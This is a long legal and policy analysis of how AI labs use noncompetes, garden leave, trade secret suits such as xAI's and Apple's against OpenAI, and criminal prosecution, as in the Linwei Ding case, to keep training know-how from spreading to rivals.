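Google's claim to follow market standards has some support. The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have noncompetes, typically of around six months, and that more than 40% of people earning £100,000 or more have one. DeepMind's six-month periods are therefore ordinary for London, though its year-long ones are less so. If DeepMind's continued pay covers the time after employment ends, it is more than English law requires.

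### The government's review

British governments have reviewed noncompetes three times in ten years without yet changing the law. The 2016 review concluded that they were a "valuable and necessary tool" for employers, according to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*. After a second review, which began in 2020, ministers announced a three-month cap in May 2023 but never legislated for it. The current government published a working paper in November 2025 and took responses until February 2026.

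The options in the paper would have very different effects on DeepMind's researchers. A ban that protected only people below a salary threshold would not help them. A three-month cap would halve the six-month periods and cut the year-long ones by three quarters. The paper also raises the possibility of a cap that depends on company size, for example three months for companies with more than 250 employees and six months for smaller ones, which would restrict Google more than a startup. A complete ban would void the noncompetes.

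None of these options would directly limit garden leave. The paper mentions that employers might use it instead of noncompetes, and counts this as a possible gain for workers because they would be paid. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that garden leave is in effect a paid noncompete and that the paper does not consider it in detail. After a ban, DeepMind could write longer notice periods into its contracts and keep researchers from joining rivals for much the same time. In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts this response across London's financial and professional firms.

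In September 2026, 22 technology founders and executives, including the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, signed an open letter asking ministers to curb noncompetes, extended notice periods and garden leave, according to *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026). The letter came from Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind employees. Its signatories called labour mobility "a classic collective action problem", because no company wants to drop its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs. Aschenbrenner used the same reasoning but reached the opposite conclusion, that each lab would restrict its staff too little because security slows the lab that adopts it.

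On October 9 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, pledged a law to stop noncompetes from preventing promising startups from hiring. He called it a Bosman ruling for the innovation sector, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Reforming non-compete clauses* (2026). The Bosman ruling of 1995 let European footballers change clubs without a transfer fee once their contracts had expired. The comparison suits a ban on noncompetes, but researchers on notice still have to see out their contracts, as footballers do.

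The government may go further than the comparison suggests. Before the speech, *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (Lyon, 2026) reported that ministers also planned to act against lengthy notice periods. Afterwards the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at notice periods, according to *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The announcement set out no mechanism, as *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (Crane, 2026) noted the same day, and the autumn Budget only promised details in early 2027.

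Opponents want a narrower reform or none. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reports that finance and consulting lobby groups asked Burnham to reform noncompetes rather than scrap them. The Employment Lawyers Association argued in its response to the working paper (ELA, 2026) that the evidence does not show that noncompetes reduce job mobility or limit the spread of innovation. That is hard to reconcile with the American studies of inventors, although those studies measure the effect of US state law. The government's four stated objectives are a more mobile workforce, easier recruitment, more competition and innovation, and protection for workers, and they do not include keeping dangerous know-how in few hands.

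### Pay in Germany and four years in Florida

Some countries permit longer restraints than England but make the employer pay for them. Germany allows up to two years after employment ends, and a clause without compensation does not bind the employee. France and Italy also require payment. A duty to pay gives an employer a reason to restrict only the people whose knowledge is worth the money. The law firm Mishcon de Reya observes that the main British options do not include compulsory pay. The previous government considered and rejected it in 2023.

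Florida has moved in the opposite direction from California and Washington State. Its CHOICE Act, which took effect in July 2025, lets employers restrict highly paid staff for up to four years. It applies to people whose salary is more than twice the average wage in the relevant county, which would include almost any frontier AI researcher. The employer can choose between two kinds of agreement:

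- Under a garden leave agreement, the employee gives up to four years' notice and the employer pays base salary and benefits throughout. After the first 90 days the employee need not do any work.
- Under a noncompete agreement, the employee may not do similar work for a competitor for up to four years after leaving, and the employer does not have to pay. Any part of a garden leave period that the employee spent not working counts towards the four years.

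The act also reverses the English rule that an employer such as DeepMind must first show why it needs a restraint. When an employer asks for an injunction under a valid agreement, the court must grant it unless the employee or the new employer proves one of a few defences by clear and convincing evidence. One defence is that the new job involves no similar work and no use of confidential information.

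None of the best-known frontier labs has its headquarters in Florida, so the act's immediate effect on them is small. But a lab could put its most sensitive work there if it wanted to keep staff from joining competitors for years. If a researcher then moved to California, courts in the two states could issue contradictory orders.

### How much of a head start leave removes

Garden leave protects a secret only if a rival would not find the method on its own before the leave ends. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the length of leave matters.

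Suppose a researcher leaves with one valuable training method that the rival has not yet discovered. Let D be the time the rival would take to discover it alone, and assume that D is exponentially distributed with mean m months, so the chance of discovery in the next month is the same however long the rival has already been looking. The researcher joins the rival after T months of leave and hands over the method at once. If the rival has already found it, the researcher adds nothing. Otherwise the rival saves the time it would still have needed, D − T.

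The probability that the rival is still ignorant after T months is e^(−T/m). Because the chance of discovery never changes, a rival that is still ignorant has an average of m months left to go. The expected head start is the product of the two:

m · e^(−T/m)

| Length of leave | Expected head start if m = 6 months | Expected head start if m = 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 18.0 months |
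| 3 months (the cap that UK ministers announced in 2023) | 3.6 | 15.2 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 12.9 |
| 12 months | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 48 months (Florida's maximum) | almost 0 | 1.3 |

If rivals usually need six months to work out a secret themselves, a six-month leave removes nearly two thirds of the head start a departing employee could give them, and a second six months adds little. If they usually need eighteen months, a year of leave removes only about half. A restriction long enough to protect a secret that takes eighteen months to work out would be far longer than an English court would normally enforce.

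It is hard to measure m directly, because labs seldom reveal when they found a method or worked out someone else's, but there is some indirect evidence. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model, in January 2025 and published its training method. That four-month gap probably underestimates m, since OpenAI had the method for some time before the release, and competitors learned from the release that such training worked. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. That estimate is based on test scores, so it also reflects differences in computing power, and distillation can shorten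 the gap without any rediscovery.

DeepMind delays some sensitive papers by six months, which suggests that it expects much of their commercial value to have gone by then. But it may also have kept the delay short to avoid driving away more researchers.

These clues favour the six-month case for methods that a rival can infer from a released model. For a trick in preparing data that leaves no trace in the product, eighteen months may be more realistic. Departing researchers know both kinds of secret. If half of a researcher's secrets last a mean of six months and half a mean of eighteen, the average head start left per secret after a year's leave is about five months, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the slower half. Leave therefore removes most of the value of secrets that spread quickly and much less of the value of those that spread slowly.

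The calculation also leaves out other leaks. DeepMind has about 1,200 employees in London, according to Steinhorn, and many of its methods are presumably known to Google colleagues in California, who can resign and join a competitor the next day. Suppose a rival would take an average of eighteen months to find a method alone and nine months to hire someone from California who knows it. If both chances are constant and independent, the mean time until the rival has the method by either route is 1/(1/18 + 1/9), or six months. The head start a London employee can hand over after a year then falls from 9.2 months to 0.8, but mainly because the rival probably already has the method by another route.

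### What leave costs

Researchers on full pay lose little immediate income, but they may miss out on the job they were leaving for. A startup that needs an engineer now may not keep the job open for months, and one former DeepMind employee told Business Insider that a year is "forever in AI". Because the field changes so quickly, researchers' skills also become outdated, as their old employer's secrets do. An unpaid noncompete is much harsher, and the Department for Business and Trade wants to protect workers who spend six to twelve months outside their field and cannot afford a legal challenge.

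The direct cost to the employer is paying a salary for no work. That cost rises with each month and each person, which encourages a lab to reserve long leave for the people who know most. Leave terms can also put off recruits, which may matter to DeepMind because its share of hires has fallen. Nolan reported that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Nolan's interviews with current and former staff point to cash offers, low morale and the lure of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, not to garden leave, so the contracts may have had little to do with the decline.

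Garden leave can delay a move, but it does not stop people from resigning. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion for a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Long restrictions are a greater obstacle for startups with less money, which may have no other experienced people to hire.

The field loses the work that idle researchers would have done and some of the exchange of ideas that the studies of US noncompetes link to patenting. Leave also applies regardless of the kind of work, so a specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities may have to wait as long as someone who makes training cheaper, even though spreading the specialist's knowledge would probably make the industry safer. An employer could shorten safety researchers' leave or let them join a government institute at once, but the law does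 not require it to.

### Why leave does not stop a deliberate leak

Garden leave controls where researchers work but has much less effect on whom they talk to. A training secret may take only a sentence or two to describe, and a researcher on fully paid leave can send it to a rival in a minute. That would breach the duty of confidence, which applies with or without leave, but the employer could act only after discovering the message.

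Garden leave lets a lab cut off a departing researcher's access to code, documents and internal meetings months before the new job begins. This stops the researcher from learning anything further and prevents last-minute copying. But someone who plans to take files can copy them before resigning, as Linwei Ding did at Google.

Moving abroad weakens the restriction further. A researcher who joins a developer in a country that ignores English judgments risks little beyond losing pay and any assets in Britain. A researcher who moves from London to San Francisco has some protection under California's 2024 statute on noncompetes signed elsewhere. The statute is less certain to help someone who still owes DeepMind notice, because that person would still be an employee.

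Garden leave most reliably delays people who intend to honour their contracts. They might still use know-how at a rival without noticing, which a promise of secrecy cannot prevent, but leave lets that know-how go out of date before they arrive. Someone who means to pass on secrets can do so during the leave, and the old employer's remedy is then to sue for misappropriation.

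## Trade secret suits by xAI and Apple against OpenAI

An employer that sues over a leaked secret has to prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees left to work there, and lost before trial. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over hardware secrets, and by October a judge was leaning towards granting Apple an early injunction. xAI also sued one of its former engineers, and within days it had an order keeping him out of AI work at any competitor.

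### What the owner has to prove

The owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, or under state law, which in almost every state follows a model law called the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The federal and state definitions of a trade secret are nearly identical. Under both, even carefully guarded information does not qualify if others who could profit from it generally know it or could easily discover it by proper means.

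AI training methods can qualify as trade secrets. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler describes xAI's claims against OpenAI. xAI listed the source code and architecture of its Grok models, its training and fine-tuning methods, the design of its computing clusters and its data-centre plans. To show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep these secret, it cited confidentiality agreements, limits on who could see the code, monitoring of unusual downloads, and certificates in which departing employees confirmed that they had returned or deleted everything. Knowledge of what failed can also qualify, because it saves a rival from repeating the failure.

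As under English law, the employer has no claim on an employee's general skill and experience, and nothing the lab has published counts as a trade secret. Tishler notes that a growing number of courts also require the owner to identify the secret precisely when it sues. A particular schedule of training steps could be described that precisely, but much tacit know-how could not.

Someone is liable for misappropriation if they acquire a trade secret when they know, or have reason to know, that it came through improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of confidence. They are also liable if they disclose or use a secret without consent when they know, or have reason to know, that it came through such means or under a duty to keep it confidential. Independently discovering the same method is lawful, as is working it out from a product bought on the open market. The act also gives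 immunity to people who confidentially report suspected crimes to officials, and a separate federal statute makes deliberate theft of trade secrets a crime.

A trade secret claim does not require a copied file. In Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that a client list memorised by former employees was protected in the same way as a written one. A researcher who recites a training recipe from memory can therefore be as liable as one who emails it, though the old employer will find the recital harder to discover and prove.

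A court can order someone to stop misappropriating a secret, or not to start, and to take steps such as returning files. In extraordinary circumstances it can have officers seize the material before the defendant knows about the suit. It can award damages for the owner's loss and the defendant's gain, and add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

An injunction can last as long as the information stays secret. Under the uniform act, a court may extend it for a reasonable time after that to remove the defendant's head start. To decide on an extension, a judge has to estimate how long the rival would have taken to find the method by itself. How much garden leave achieves also depends on that length of time.

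### Orders that keep someone out of a job

Under the DTSA, a federal court may not issue an injunction that would "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". It may put conditions on the new job, but it must base them on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work, such as California's section 16600.

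These limits target inevitable disclosure, the doctrine that a court may bar an employee from a new job because they could not avoid using the old employer's secrets there. The best-known case is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew the company's pricing, marketing and distribution plans for the coming year. In late 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, which made the sports drink Gatorade, a competitor of PepsiCo's All Sport. Redmond had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and PepsiCo did not accuse him of taking documents.

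A federal judge in Illinois nevertheless barred Redmond from starting at Quaker until May 1995, and the appeals court in Chicago upheld the order under Illinois law. It reasoned that he could not make decisions about Gatorade without drawing on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player has joined the opposing team with the playbook just before a big game. The judges also gave weight to the fact that Redmond had misled his superiors about whether he had already accepted the job.

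The California Court of Appeal rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, had moved to its competitor Kwikset. Like Redmond, he had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court held that the doctrine would in effect add a noncompete to his contract after the fact, without his agreement and against the state's policy of letting people change jobs.

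California courts can still act against a threatened leak, but they look at the defendant's conduct. In Central Valley General Hospital v. Smith (2008), the Court of Appeal gave three examples of what could amount to a threat, none of which was taking a similar job at a competitor: the defendant has already misused some of the secrets, intends to misuse them, or wrongly refuses to return them after the owner has asked.

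The DTSA leaves state trade secret law in place, so an employer in Illinois can still ask for an order like PepsiCo's under the state statute. Other states are divided on inevitable disclosure, and Maryland's highest court rejected it in 2004. The doctrine is unavailable in practice to the frontier labs, most of which are in California. It is the only part of civil trade secret law that could stop remembered knowledge from spreading when there is no sign that the researcher means to reveal it. It has the same drawbacks as a noncompete and is harder on the employee, who never agreed to the restriction.

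### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, an early engineer at xAI, signed its confidentiality agreement in February 2024. OpenAI offered him a job on July 28, 2025, and he had accepted by August 1. xAI sued him on August 28, accusing him of copying its entire code base to a personal cloud account. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that he resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, and that he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets and trying to cover his tracks.

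Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a temporary restraining order five days later. Its terms, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), went well beyond telling Li to keep quiet:

- He had to hand over his existing devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information.
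- He had to list every place where he had stored or opened that information.
- He could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all the confidential information he held had been deleted.
- Until then, he also could not discuss generative AI with anyone who worked for, supplied or bought from those companies.

The ban on generative AI work resembled the orders that the DTSA forbids, but Li could still have taken a job outside generative AI, and deleting the copied data would have ended the ban. The order also rested on his contract and on evidence about his conduct. It is a weak precedent, though, because nobody fully argued how far such an order may go. Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue a temporary order, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. The order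 left xAI to confirm the deletion, which gave the company some control over when Li could work for a rival.

Li's right not to incriminate himself soon made it harder for xAI to trace its data. The day before xAI sued, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers. His lawyers argued that listing the places where he kept xAI's data would help prosecutors prove a crime. On September 9 Lin ruled that Li must attend a deposition but could refuse individual questions. He later refused to say whether he had shared any secrets with OpenAI. A criminal investigation can therefore make containment harder, because it gives the suspect a reason and a right not to say where the copies went.

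The temporary order was due to expire on October 7, 2025 unless the judge or the parties extended it, and Lin scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for December 2. OpenAI had already withdrawn its job offer to Li. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), which covers the dispute up to June 2026, mentions no judgment or settlement in the suit against Li.

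xAI had obtained most of the protection a court could give against the spread of its know-how. Li did not go to OpenAI, and investigators had his devices. Li may be the only person who knows whether any copy had already reached someone else.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

On September 24, 2025, xAI sued OpenAI itself. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited eight xAI employees to get the company's secrets, and that two of them, Li and the engineer Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code around the time they accepted their offers. OpenAI replied that the complaint did not show it had received or used any of those secrets. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's law firm, OpenAI argued in its motion to dismiss that xAI was relying on the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which California does not recognise.

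At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), circulated before the hearing, gave Lin's provisional views. She saw no sign that OpenAI had told anyone to take files. An OpenAI recruiter had sent Li the message "nw!" around the time of one of Li's downloads, but xAI did not know what Li had written to prompt it.

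Lin then considered whether OpenAI could be liable for what its new employees did. An employer can be responsible for an employee who uses a stolen secret at work, at least partly for the employer's benefit, even if the employer forbids it. But the use has to happen after the person starts work. She went through the eight people in turn:

| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | Why it was not enough |
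|---|---|---|
| Li | Downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Fraiture | Copied source code to his own device a day after accepting OpenAI's offer | No facts suggested that he used it after starting work, about a month later |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him for a certificate on leaving | People can have many reasons to be hostile to an old employer |
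| Two employees | Shared information with an unnamed third party | The information may not have been a trade secret, and nothing showed that they shared it for OpenAI's benefit |
| One employee | Tried to get into xAI's information | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | Nothing specific | There was no conduct to assess |

Fraiture's case is the most instructive for other labs. Lin thought that even if he took the code, holding OpenAI liable without evidence of use would expose any employer to liability for unknowingly hiring someone who had taken files. She described that as "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession". OpenAI says Fraiture deleted the material before he joined.

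Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026 and gave xAI until March 17 to amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation. Lin refused, reasoning that a plaintiff should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

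The amended complaint focused on Li's job interview. xAI now said that OpenAI had pursued him because he worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for Grok 4, areas where xAI claimed OpenAI was behind. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding good outputs, and post-training is the work done on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI asked candidates to present a past project, and Li presented to engineers in the same fields. His slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, which of them worked best, and the problems xAI had run into.

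Lin dismissed the suit again on June 15, this time without permission to amend. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she held that asking candidates about their previous work is a routine part of hiring, and that xAI had alleged no facts suggesting OpenAI had asked for anything confidential. She reasoned that a different rule would put employers at risk whenever they asked about a candidate's experience.

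xAI also argued that the interviewers must have realised they were hearing secrets, because the first slide carried the words "confidential material". Lin found that this took three inferences, each with an obvious alternative:

- Li showed that slide or read the label aloud, when he might have used the slides only as notes.
- The interviewers took "confidential" to refer to xAI's information, when it might have referred to Li's own promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment private.
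- They understood the information to be a trade secret, when it might have been merely sensitive.

xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint, so the judge could not tell how detailed they were. She contrasted the case with Genentech v. JHL Biotech (2019), in which the defendant had allegedly received a report bearing Genentech's name and marked confidential, along with an instruction not to show it to others. An xAI engineer had confirmed that Li's slides contained several trade secrets, but that did not show that an engineer at OpenAI would have recognised them.

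Lin added a second ground that could matter more for other labs. Even if OpenAI had known what it was hearing, listening would not have been enough, because acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires active conduct, not passive receipt. She relied partly on Silvaco v. Intel (2010), a California case about chip-design software. Silvaco's source code had ended up in another company's product, which Intel bought and ran without seeing the code. The court held that running the software was not a use of the secret, much as eating a pie is not a use of the recipe.

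The pie comparison also suggests that trade secret law could do little about a model's customers. If a developer trains a dangerous model with a stolen method, the method's owner may be able to sue the developer. Users who only run the model would have a strong defence, because they never had the method.

The ruling does not make it lawful to reveal a former employer's secrets in an interview. Li could still be liable for doing so, and so could a hiring lab that knowingly used what it heard. But a lab that asks open questions and hears secrets is safe until the former employer can show that the lab used them, and it has some incentive not to find out whether what a candidate says is confidential. Defendants are also responsible for what they had "reason to know", which limits this incentive, though the rule did not help xAI.

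### Why use is hard to prove

In most industries, trade secret owners infer that a competitor used their secrets from its products. Tishler gives the example of WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), in which a self-driving car company accused two former executives of taking its source code to a new rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that WeRide's expert said it could not have developed alone in that time. AllRide's cars also had their radar in the middle of the front of the roof, like WeRide's and unlike most competitors'. This evidence was enough for a preliminary injunction. In another case, against the design-software company ZWCAD, the telling sign was that its product had the same unusual bugs as Autodesk's.

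Signs like these are hard to interpret in AI. Labs release more capable models every few months, so a sudden improvement is ordinary. If rivals often rediscover a method within about half a year, as the gap between OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models suggests, then fast progress is weak evidence of theft. A lab repeating a rival's peculiar mistake would be stronger evidence, but a plaintiff would need luck to spot this from outside.

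Tishler attributes much of the difficulty to the opacity of neural networks, and quotes the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic admitting that they do not fully understand how their models work. Opacity seems to be only part of the difficulty, because a stolen recipe can be found in training code, experiment records or internal messages without explaining the model's inner workings. The defendant holds this evidence, and the plaintiff normally gets to see it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. xAI never reached discovery against OpenAI.

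Lawsuits can also harm people other than the company that sues. OpenAI claimed that xAI sued in bad faith, and under the DTSA a plaintiff who does so can be made to pay the other side's legal fees. Tishler reports that most courts require both a baseless claim and an improper motive, and seldom award fees, so the rule is a weak deterrent to a rich company that wants to scare its staff out of leaving. xAI's complaint named people whom the company did not accuse of taking anything, and OpenAI asked the judge to strike those passages as an attempt to smear those people.

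### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's case concerns consumer hardware and has little direct bearing on dangerous AI. It matters here because Apple has done much better than xAI against the same company in the same federal court, though before a different judge. In July 2026 Apple filed its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) against OpenAI, the device startup io Products (which OpenAI had bought), and two former Apple employees. They are Tang Yew Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who spent more than 24 years at Apple, and Chang Liu, an engineer who moved to OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years at Apple.

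According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), Apple alleges a pattern of institutional misconduct in which OpenAI used former employees, job interviews and suppliers to obtain product designs, manufacturing methods and supplier information. Apple also claims that Liu kept a company laptop after leaving Apple and later discovered a flaw in its authentication. OpenAI denies the accusations. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it said that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and published messages between Liu and Apple in its defence.

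Apple then asked OpenAI for five commitments, including to stop using Apple's confidential information, preserve evidence, and allow forensic inspection of devices, cloud storage, email and workplace chat, as 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reported. When the companies did not reach a deal, Apple asked the court on August 3 for a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case was decided. The request covered OpenAI and both former employees, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The hearing was set for October 1.

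By the middle of October the judge had said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. On October 13 he told OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's worries about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. OpenAI then offered not to use the disputed information while the case continued. A company that didn't have Apple's secrets would lose nothing by making this offer, though AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) treated it as close to an admission. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI also agreed to take forensic images (exact copies of a device's storage) from 14 employees' devices. At that point the judge had still not issued an injunction.

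OpenAI had not filed a countersuit by then either, but on October 14 it told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* says OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly bring counterclaims. Such claims would increase the risks for both sides. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) had pointed out that discovery could force two secretive companies to reveal how they recruit, build hardware and guard their information.

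Several differences help explain why Apple has got further than xAI. Liu and Tan both took jobs at OpenAI, whereas Li never started work there, which made xAI's case harder. Tan is also a senior executive, and a court can more easily attribute a senior executive's knowledge and conduct to the company. Use of a trade secret is also easier to show in a physical product, which can be taken apart and compared with Apple's designs, than in a training method.

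Tishler observes that the order keeping Li away from OpenAI also removed xAI's best argument that OpenAI had used what he took. A company suing for money might be tempted to wait until the new employer has used the secret, but waiting would undermine efforts to prevent proliferation because the know-how would already have spread to that employer.

### Copied files and remembered methods

The strongest allegations in these suits involve a code base in a cloud account, source code sent to a personal device, or a laptop that an employee kept, all of which can leave traces that an examiner can find. xAI did not succeed where it could show only that people had moved to similar jobs. Li's interview presentation falls between these cases, because he spoke about his work from a set of slides and xAI could not show what he had said.

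The remedies have the same gap. Li could in principle have regained his freedom to work on generative AI by giving up the files, but he could not have given up what he remembered about training Grok. Under the DTSA, that memory alone would not have justified any condition on his next job. OpenAI's undertaking to Apple has a similar weakness, because forensic images can show whether 14 people hold Apple's documents but not whether one of them solves a design problem Apple's way from memory.

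CSIS's objection that trade secret law acts too slowly, and only after the secret is out, is therefore partly right. xAI obtained an order within five days of suing Li, much faster than the years CSIS had in mind. But by then about a month had passed since he accepted OpenAI's offer, and xAI had first had to notice the copying and confront him. The delay mattered less than it might have because OpenAI is a well-known American company and withdrew its offer once the allegations surfaced. A developer that wanted the code and did not fear an American court could have obtained a copy before xAI sued.

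## The Linwei Ding prosecution, the June 2026 export order and moves abroad

The suits over xAI's and Apple's secrets got as far as they did because the defendants lived or did business in the United States. When a researcher moves to a country that ignores American orders, governments still have powers that employers lack. They can seize someone's devices before a flight, bring criminal charges, cut a foreign company off from American investors, and forbid a lab to share its technology with foreign staff. Between 2024 and 2026 the US government used each of these powers in connection with AI.

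### Why civil orders lose force abroad

American courts can enforce an injunction by fining or jailing people for contempt, and a company that wins damages can collect them from bank accounts, shares and wages. Little of this works against an engineer who has moved to Beijing with their savings. The old employer would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the American order, and no treaty between the two countries requires the court to do so. Chinese courts have enforced some American money judgments since 2017, but the Supreme People's Court's guidance on such cases excludes intellectual property and unfair competition, which covers trade secrets in China. A Chinese court is even less likely to enforce an order forbidding someone to work at a Chinese company.

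Private law works better against a foreign company that has customers or assets in the United States. Three engineers left Motorola's Malaysian office for the Chinese radio maker Hytera and took thousands of confidential documents, and in 2020 an American jury awarded Motorola hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024 Hytera pursued a related case in Shenzhen, in violation of the American judge's orders. The judge temporarily banned it from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world, and Hytera moved to withdraw the case. A startup with no American customers or assets would have had no reason to comply.

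Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) lists criminal enforcement among the tools that often fall short when the thief is overseas. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so prosecutors have to catch a suspect before departure or in a third country. They nearly missed Linwei Ding, whose flight to Beijing was due to leave the day after the FBI searched his home.

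### What Ding took, and his companies in China

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. His contract required him to hold Google's confidential information in strict confidence, to keep no copies after leaving, and to do no outside work directly related to Google's business. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023.

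The trade secrets in those files fell into seven categories. Three concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, and covered the specifications of its parts, the machines and systems built from it, and the software that manages them. Two covered the machines and software Google uses to link graphics processors (GPUs), the more common kind of AI chip. The last two covered the hardware and software of a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

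These secrets covered how to make thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, which a developer must be able to do before it can train a large model. None described how to train a particular model. Google had written the GPU software for its own machines, but the designs were potentially more useful in China than the TPU files because developers there also have to link many GPUs.

Less than a month after the copying began, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from October 2022 to March 2023 and helped Rongshu raise money. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, invested in it for a 7% stake. In one document,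 Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google did not know about either company.

In December 2023 Google noticed another upload by Ding. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier copying. On January 6, 2024 the FBI seized his devices, and a week later agents obtained a warrant for the contents of his cloud accounts. They arrested him in California that March.

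The government acted within eight days of Google's discovery, but by then the first uploads were more than nineteen months old, and Ding had spent over five months in China with his copies stored in a cloud account. A criminal investigation of a theft like this usually starts when the owner reports it, so it depends on how quickly the owner notices. Ding had also signed most of the promises an employer can ask for, including a certificate of deletion, but they did little to restrain him.

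### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 they raised that to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and cover copying, sending or possessing a secret without permission as well as stealing it.

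| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who the defendant expects to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one |
| Harm to the owner | The defendant must intend or know that the owner will be injured | No such requirement |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine per count for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
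| Outcome for Ding by the autumn of 2026 | Seven convictions, which he is appealing | Seven convictions, which the judge threw out and prosecutors are trying to restore |

The act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or permanent resident, or if something done in the United States furthered the crime. It therefore covers a researcher who copies files in San Francisco and hands them over in Shanghai, though the police may be unable to make an arrest.

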